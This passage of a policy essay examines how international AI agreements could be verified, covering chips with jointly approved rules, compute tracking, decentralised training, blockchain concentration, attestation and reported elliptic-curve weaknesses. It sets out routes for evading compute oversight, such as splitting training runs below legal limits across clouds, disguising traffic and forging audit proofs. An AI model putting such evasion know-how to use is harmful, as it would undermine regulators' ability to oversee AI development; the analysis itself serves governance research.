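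The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing models before release. After the presidents met again in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

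Of these steps, the military commitment is the closest to a rule, but it would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious effort, because armies won't let rivals examine the weapons closely. None of the reported outcomes limits training or lets inspectors into data centres.

Some American analysts want US-China talks on AI to stay limited. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a modest exchange of technical practices over anything resembling arms control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes trading chips for Chinese safety commitments and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. It notes that at talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy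 experts who wanted export controls lifted.

A modest exchange could still help lead to a stronger agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection during the Cold War. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

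### Chips with jointly approved rules

AI chips could be built to block violations of an agreement, rather than leaving inspectors to report them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a ban on training models above a certain size unless they pass safety tests. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could have the power to change the rules, and the processor would accept a change only if it had the required digital signatures.

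Suppose five governments pay for a joint AI project, and its chips accept a new rule only if four of the five sign it. The existing rules might allow only training code that the members have approved and keep the weights encrypted everywhere except on the project's own chips. No three members could take over the project by changing its rules, and any two could block a change. The country that hosts the machines could seize the building, but opening an enclosure to get around the rules should disable the chip inside.

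The protection depends on how independent the members are. If four always vote together, the fifth has no real say. Requiring all five signatures would protect every member, but any one could then stop the others from closing a dangerous loophole. In a deadlock, the chips would at least keep working under the old rules, whereas under Buterin's proposal for weekly permissions they would stop.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a lasting vote could also make conflict less likely, because a country with a strong army but weak AI might otherwise feel pressure to use its army before its position worsens. Governments could deliberately divide chip production so that no state or bloc could produce chips alone, to keep any country from leaving the arrangement and making its own unrestricted ones. No state has a complete domestic supply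 chain for frontier chips today.

Countries that didn't make these chips would have to be able to trust them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source designs, but a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Harack and colleagues warn that nobody can verify the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest putting the checks in separate devices, which older and simpler factories could make while both sides watch. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

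Early versions might be limited to weaker security and simpler rules. Chips may also never be suited to checking compliance with some rules. A chip can count the operations in a training run, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using a model to help a customer or to defraud one.

### Tracking compute and spreading it out

These agreements are easiest to verify when the chips are in a few large buildings, and decentralised training is meant to make such buildings unnecessary. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet-based training staying far behind the frontier. If volunteers could train a frontier model on thousands of scattered computers, an agreement between governments might not limit the most capable models.

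In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposed agreements to see which parts would fail as dangerous models came to need less compute. They expect searches for hidden data centres to fail before monitoring of known sites or new chips does. Satellites can reliably find a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

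At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a site just below that size could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months. Ten such sites working together for a year could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Even if slow connections cut that by a third, the total would still exceed the compute used for Grok 4.

Records of who owns the chips have gaps too. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

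A developer could also use large, known data centres without attracting attention. Kryś and colleagues describe how it could split a large training run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the legal limit. It could disguise the traffic between the parts by exchanging updates even less often than INTELLECT-1's computers did. If a network had no central operator, governments would have nobody they could order to stop.

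Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. So few companies make advanced chips and their memory that inspectors could record nearly every new chip, wherever it went. They also suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text but too slow for training updates.

Research on decentralised training is making limits on chips' outside connections less effective. Suppose 128 chips produce a million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, and so need an outside connection of 32 megabits a second. At that speed, an uncompressed update for a model with 72 billion weights would take 20 hours to send. Covenant-72B's compression would cut that to about eight minutes.

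Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that decentralised training will work almost as well as ordinary training, and still think verification is possible. But inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Jointly governed chips might remove much of this work, because each would enforce the rules wherever it was. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests most compute could then go largely untracked and uninspected.

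Neither answer deals well with gaming cards like those many Pluralis-8B contributors used. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to regulate them or limit what they can do. A rule that covered every good gaming card would apply to hardware in millions of homes.

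For now, volunteer networks use so much less compute than the leading developers that rivals could leave them out of an agreement on frontier training. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve.

The two hopes would conflict sooner if an agreement froze the frontier. A network using a thousandth of the leaders' compute and growing 20-fold a year would reach the limit in about 2.3 years, compared with roughly five if the leaders kept growing. Growth in 2026 was much slower, but a network that did reach the limit would have to accept the same controls as a large company.

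### Who would gain from an agreement?

An agreement could spread power within the countries that signed it, because several developers could keep competing if their government no longer saw a need to merge them. A compute limit on training would also let smaller developers catch up in training compute, although the leaders could still use their extra chips for experiments and inference.

Between countries, verified agreements would probably increase centralisation. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system strict enough to prevent violations, in which chips stay in monitored facilities, governments normally refuse to transfer chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, and untracked factories stop production. The United States and China already have most of the world's compute. Under this system, a country with almost none would find it even harder to build its own.

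Some supporters of verification have a reason to welcome concentration. Scher and Thiergart note that centralising compute, for example through export controls, makes it easier to track because fewer governments have to take part. An agreement between two governments would also be easier to negotiate than one among fifty, but the other forty-eight would have no say in it.

Nuclear treaties offer precedents for both limiting the leading powers and entrenching their lead. The START treaties reduced the arsenals of the two largest nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required its other members not to acquire such weapons. An AI agreement could combine the two by limiting the leaders and barring everyone else from catching up.

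Better verification could instead give outsiders more access. US export bans block harmless uses along with military ones, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some of them with rules about particular uses. Countries outside the leading group could also receive votes over jointly governed chips or a share in a common project.

The leading governments would have to offer these concessions, and verification gives them little reason to. They need each other's cooperation because each could break the agreement and race ahead, while most other countries have too little compute to pose that threat. A verified agreement between the leaders would therefore be more likely to preserve their joint control than disperse it, unless they needed something from other countries, such as chip-making equipment from the Netherlands or advanced packaging from Taiwan.

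## Does verification create new centres of control?

Even a system that lets people check one another needs someone to run its machines, write its software and hold its keys. Critics of cryptographic verification argue that these people become new authorities, often less visible than the old ones. Blockchains are the longest-running test of this objection, because Bitcoin has let anyone check every payment since 2009.

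### Why open networks concentrate

In 2014 the computer scientist David Rosenthal predicted that a few large participants would dominate any open network that pays people for contributing resources. Such a network pays the same for each unit contributed, so income rises in proportion to size. Costs rise more slowly, because a large operator buys equipment in bulk and spreads its fixed costs over more units. Larger participants therefore keep more of each dollar they earn and can use the extra profit to grow.

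The costs of running an Ethereum validator favour people who own more ether. Validators put down a deposit, called a stake, and take turns adding transactions to the shared record. Each needs at least 32 ether, worth about $46,000 on 7 December 2026. If that stake earns 3 percent a year, or $1,380, and the computer and internet connection cost $500 a year, the owner keeps 64 percent of the earnings. Someone with a hundred times as much ether can stake all of it using the same computer and keep 99.6 percent.

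Rosenthal returned to his prediction in October 2024. Bitcoin miners combine their machines in pools and share the rewards, and three pools, AntPool, ViaBTC and F2Pool, had supplied more than half of the network's computing power over the previous week. On Ethereum, the staking pool Lido held 31.7 percent of all staked ether and the exchange Coinbase held about 14 percent. Ethereum's record is made up of batches of transactions called blocks. Builders choose which transactions go into a block and in what order, and a single builder, beaverbuild, had assembled almost half of the previous month's blocks.

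Bitcoin mining became concentrated because of costs. Distrust can't explain it, since anyone can check a block on a home computer for almost nothing.

Verification did limit what the large pools could do. A group with most of the mining power could refuse to record someone's payments or reverse recent ones, but it couldn't spend another person's bitcoins, because everyone else's software would reject a payment without the owner's signature. Miners can also move their machines to another pool if theirs misbehaves.

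Ethereum's large stakers have a similar power to obstruct. Anyone with more than a third of the stake can stop the network from finalising new transactions. Lido alone was just below that threshold in Rosenthal's figures, but Lido and Coinbase together had 45.7 percent.

The software was concentrated too. Each computer on the network runs two kinds of program. The two most popular programs together had nearly 70 percent of users for one kind and 82 percent for the other. A mistake in a popular program could therefore disrupt much of the network, no matter how many people owned the machines.

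The law professor Angela Walch argues that the word "decentralised" can hide the small groups who run a blockchain, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. A regulator that wants to fine Amazon knows whom to fine, but it may not know when three pool operators and a few programmers make the important decisions about a network that is said to belong to everyone.

### Can a large pool be hard to abuse?

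Vitalik Buterin replies that an organisation can be large without giving anyone an easy way to use its power. His example is Lido, whose share of staked ether had fallen to about 24 percent when he wrote in 2025. Lido divides its stake among dozens of separate operators, and depositors can veto decisions by holders of Lido's governance token. Buterin thinks people would worry much more about a single company with the same share.

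Ethereum's score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index depends heavily on this distinction. Lido adds 24², or 576 points, if it is counted as one holder. If 30 equal operators shared its stake and acted independently, they would add only about 19 points.

The lower number is the better guide to decisions each operator makes alone, such as which transactions to include. The higher number is better for Lido's shared rules and software, because a harmful change there would affect the whole 24 percent. The veto is meant to guard against such a change, but it only helps if depositors notice the change in time.

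An AI company could copy parts of this design, for example by letting customers veto changes to its terms of service. But Lido's depositors own the ether and can withdraw it, while customers of a closed AI model can't take the model when they leave. The design would transfer better to a pool that ran open-weight models.

### Provers, deposits and votes in AI networks

Rosenthal's argument applies to the kind of network Lin and Zhang propose, in which strangers sell inference from their own graphics cards. Gamers start with an advantage because they have already bought their cards and pay only for electricity and wear. Bitcoin's first miners had the same advantage until manufacturers began selling chips built only for mining. Mining on a home computer then no longer earned enough to cover the electricity.

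Better verification might even speed up this process. A small supplier with a good reputation can charge a little more while customers distrust suppliers they don't know. Once customers can check every machine equally well, they have more reason to choose on price, and the cheapest supplier may be one with a very large data centre.

Proving could also become concentrated. If a company built a chip that made proofs ten times cheaper, it could undercut everyone who used ordinary AI chips. It couldn't forge a proof, but it could raise prices or turn customers away. A prover normally needs the full record of the calculation, so a developer that hired this company would normally have to show it the model's weights. Only developers that could afford their own proving chips would be able to produce proofs cheaply and keep their weights secret.

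Deposits favour wealthy participants because money costs them less. A provider that has to tie up $495,000 to guarantee 500 jobs, as in the earlier example, pays about $25,000 a year if it borrows at 5 percent. A start-up that borrows at 15 percent pays about $74,000 a year for the same right to take part.

Some networks also give wealthier participants more votes. Bittensor, the blockchain network used to train Covenant-72B, gives more weight to scores from validators with more tokens staked on them. Suppose one validator has 40 percent of the stake and four others have 15 percent each. The index score is 2,500, the same as for four equal holders, but the largest validator needs only one other validator to form a majority. Cryptography can confirm that the network counted every vote correctly, but it doesn't distribute the votes more evenly.

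The organisers of training networks have kept much of the control, as with Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B. Allen and colleagues describe many cryptocurrency projects as "decentralized in name only" and find that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralised governance.

### The companies behind attestation

A customer who checks a secure enclave relies on the keys of the company that made the chip. That company could certify a fake chip, and so could a thief who stole its master key. The company can also withdraw a chip's certification, which it needs to do when attackers have broken the chip's protection, but the customer may not be able to tell whether a withdrawal was necessary or political. Intel and Nvidia are both American, so the US government could order both to stop certifying machines in a particular country.

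Blockchains have come to depend on chip makers too. According to Allen and colleagues, builders now use trusted computing, which includes enclaves, to construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

Attestation can exclude people, as it already does on mobile phones. Some banking apps refuse to run on a phone whose owner has replaced the manufacturer's operating system, because the phone can't produce the attestation the app expects. The replacement may be more secure than the original, but the app accepts only software that the approving company recognises. If hospitals or governments required attestation for AI, a new chip maker or an unusual open-source system could be excluded in the same way.

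Checks built into AI chips could give whoever controls those checks much more power. A chip that reports its location to deter smuggling also reveals where its owner's data centres are. A processor that blocks forbidden training runs could also block a competitor's if the people who hold the keys changed its rules.

Such chips would also extend a government's power to equipment it has already let someone buy. An export ban today stops a Malaysian hospital from getting new chips, but the ones it already owns keep working. If those chips needed a new permission every week, the government could switch them off during a trade dispute. Buterin's all-or-none permissions would prevent the signatories from singling out the hospital, but not from shutting down everyone's chips.

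### Open designs, rival makers and split keys

Open hardware would let outsiders look for back doors instead of trusting the maker. Two open sets of factory design rules, SKY130 and GF180, already let anyone design a simple chip, but they are for manufacturing processes that leading chip makers used about 20 years ago and are mainly used for teaching. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish a chip's logic but not the final layout that the factory prints. Open hardware could work for the small part of an AI chip that guards its keys, even if the rest of the design stayed secret, but people would still have to trust the factory.

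Buying from several makers reduces dependence on any one of them. Suppose each of two makers has a 2 percent chance a year of losing control of its keys. If a customer accepts an answer only when machines from both makers agree, and the two failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 2,500. But if there is also a 1 percent chance a year that a government orders both makers to cooperate, the risk stays above 1 percent. A second American maker therefore helps less than one in another country would. The customer also pays for the work twice, because both makers' machines have to do it.

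Another remedy is to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is 42 and using it should require any two of three organisations. Someone picks a line that equals 42 at x = 0, such as 42 + 17x, and gives each organisation a share, which is the line's value at x = 1, 2 or 3. The shares are 59, 76 and 93. Any two organisations can combine their shares to work out the line and find the key. With arithmetic modulo 101, as in the sumcheck example, one share alone is consistent with every possible key. Threshold signatures let the organisations sign together without ever bringing the whole key to one place.

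Nvidia could split its master key with, say, a European regulator and a university, so that it could not certify a fake chip alone. But if Nvidia still made and installed the individual key in each chip, it could secretly keep copies and use them to sign false reports without the other two.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

All of these arrangements assume that the cryptography works. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. Because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, they are as old as the methods they affect. The companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency, designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm,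 withheld their methods and did not mention proof systems.

*AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) relays a later New York Times report, from 7 December, that the weakness involves elliptic curves. One of the newspaper's sources said only a weaker version seemed exposed, and the newspaper could not determine how serious the weakness was.

The Ethereum Foundation had warned people the day before to treat a curve called BN254 as insecure. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considered the curve vulnerable to today's computers but said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. The foundation advised users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, to withdraw their money over the coming weeks.

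Buterin also worries about BLS12-381, the curve Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks. He judged it "maybe within nation-state reach" (quoted in Halvorsen 2026, *Buterin*), but he was relying on unverified rumours. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't confirm in their statement that either curve was the one they meant.

A weak curve matters because many of the most compact proofs rely on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself s times is quick even when s is enormous, but working out s from the result should be practically impossible. In one common type of commitment, the organisers of a setup choose a secret s, publish points calculated from it, and then destroy it. A company's commitment to a formula is the point that corresponds to the formula's value at s.

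Suppose s is 4. A company commits to the formula 3x + 2, which equals 14 when x is 4. If the company could work out s from the published points, it could find another formula with the same value there, such as x + 10. Both formulas have the same commitment, so the company could commit to one and later use the other. The hospital in the earlier examples could then no longer tell from a valid proof which model had answered. In a service like Tornado Cash, a thief with a forged proof could withdraw other people's deposits.

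Hash-based proofs don't have this weakness. They commit to data with a Merkle tree, so there is no secret s to recover, and a cheat would have to find two pieces of data with the same hash. Halvorsen reports that Ethereum's developers have shifted their plans towards hash-based cryptography. Their main disadvantage is size. An elliptic-curve proof can be a few hundred bytes, while hash-based proofs are usually hundreds or thousands of times larger. That matters on a blockchain, where every byte costs money, but much less for a hospital that downloads a proof once.

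Existing AI proof systems therefore differ in how exposed they are to a weak curve. zkLLM uses BLS12-381. Attestable hasn't named its proof system, so its customers can't tell how exposed they are. Secure enclaves may also be exposed, since Intel's attestation reports carry elliptic-curve signatures, though of another type. Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings knows whether the weakness extends to those signatures.

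A broken curve would also weaken old evidence. If a company committed to its weights in 2025 and a patient sued in 2028, the company might by then be able to make a safer model match the old commitment. Publishing a hash of the same weights in 2025 would prevent this and take very little computation.

Moving to new mathematics also does not end the dependence on mathematics. That same week, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Nobody has proved that the hash functions in use are secure either, although they have survived many attempts to break them.

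Software errors are a separate danger, as with zkLLM. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a flaw their AI auditor found in a software library for OpenVM, which proves the results of ordinary programs. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make a false elliptic-curve equation pass. The flaw affected only programs that used this library, and OpenVM's developers have fixed it. The auditor ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI that anyone could use, so outsiders were able to find the flaw.

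### Two companies that know more than everyone else

Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and the officials they informed can examine the December findings in the same way. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails as "becoming the private holding" of the two companies and the officials they consult. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and worked with the US government on "what to disclose and when".

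They had good reason to withhold the methods. Thieves could use a published attack at once, while companies may need months or years to replace their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. They also argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

But defenders who don't know which algorithms are weak have to replace everything or guess. The official warnings didn't make the choice easier. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief, but in a joint statement that day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin's price fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings, and anyone who knew which curves were affected would have had a large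 advantage over them.

The companies could have proved more without publishing their methods. If the weakness lets them recover the secret number behind a point on a curve, a neutral body could generate a random point and ask them for its number. A correct answer would show that the attack worked. It would also reveal which curve was weak, so the test would be safest after most users had moved to something else.

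For audits of AI, the most troubling possibility is that a developer knows how to forge its own proofs. There is no evidence that either company has forged proofs or intends to. Still, a regulator shouldn't let a developer with secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses choose the proof system for its own audit. The regulator could require hash-based proofs, or two proofs that rely on different mathematics, so that the developer would have to break both to cheat. The second proof would require more computation, but an audit needs proofs of only a few thousand answers.
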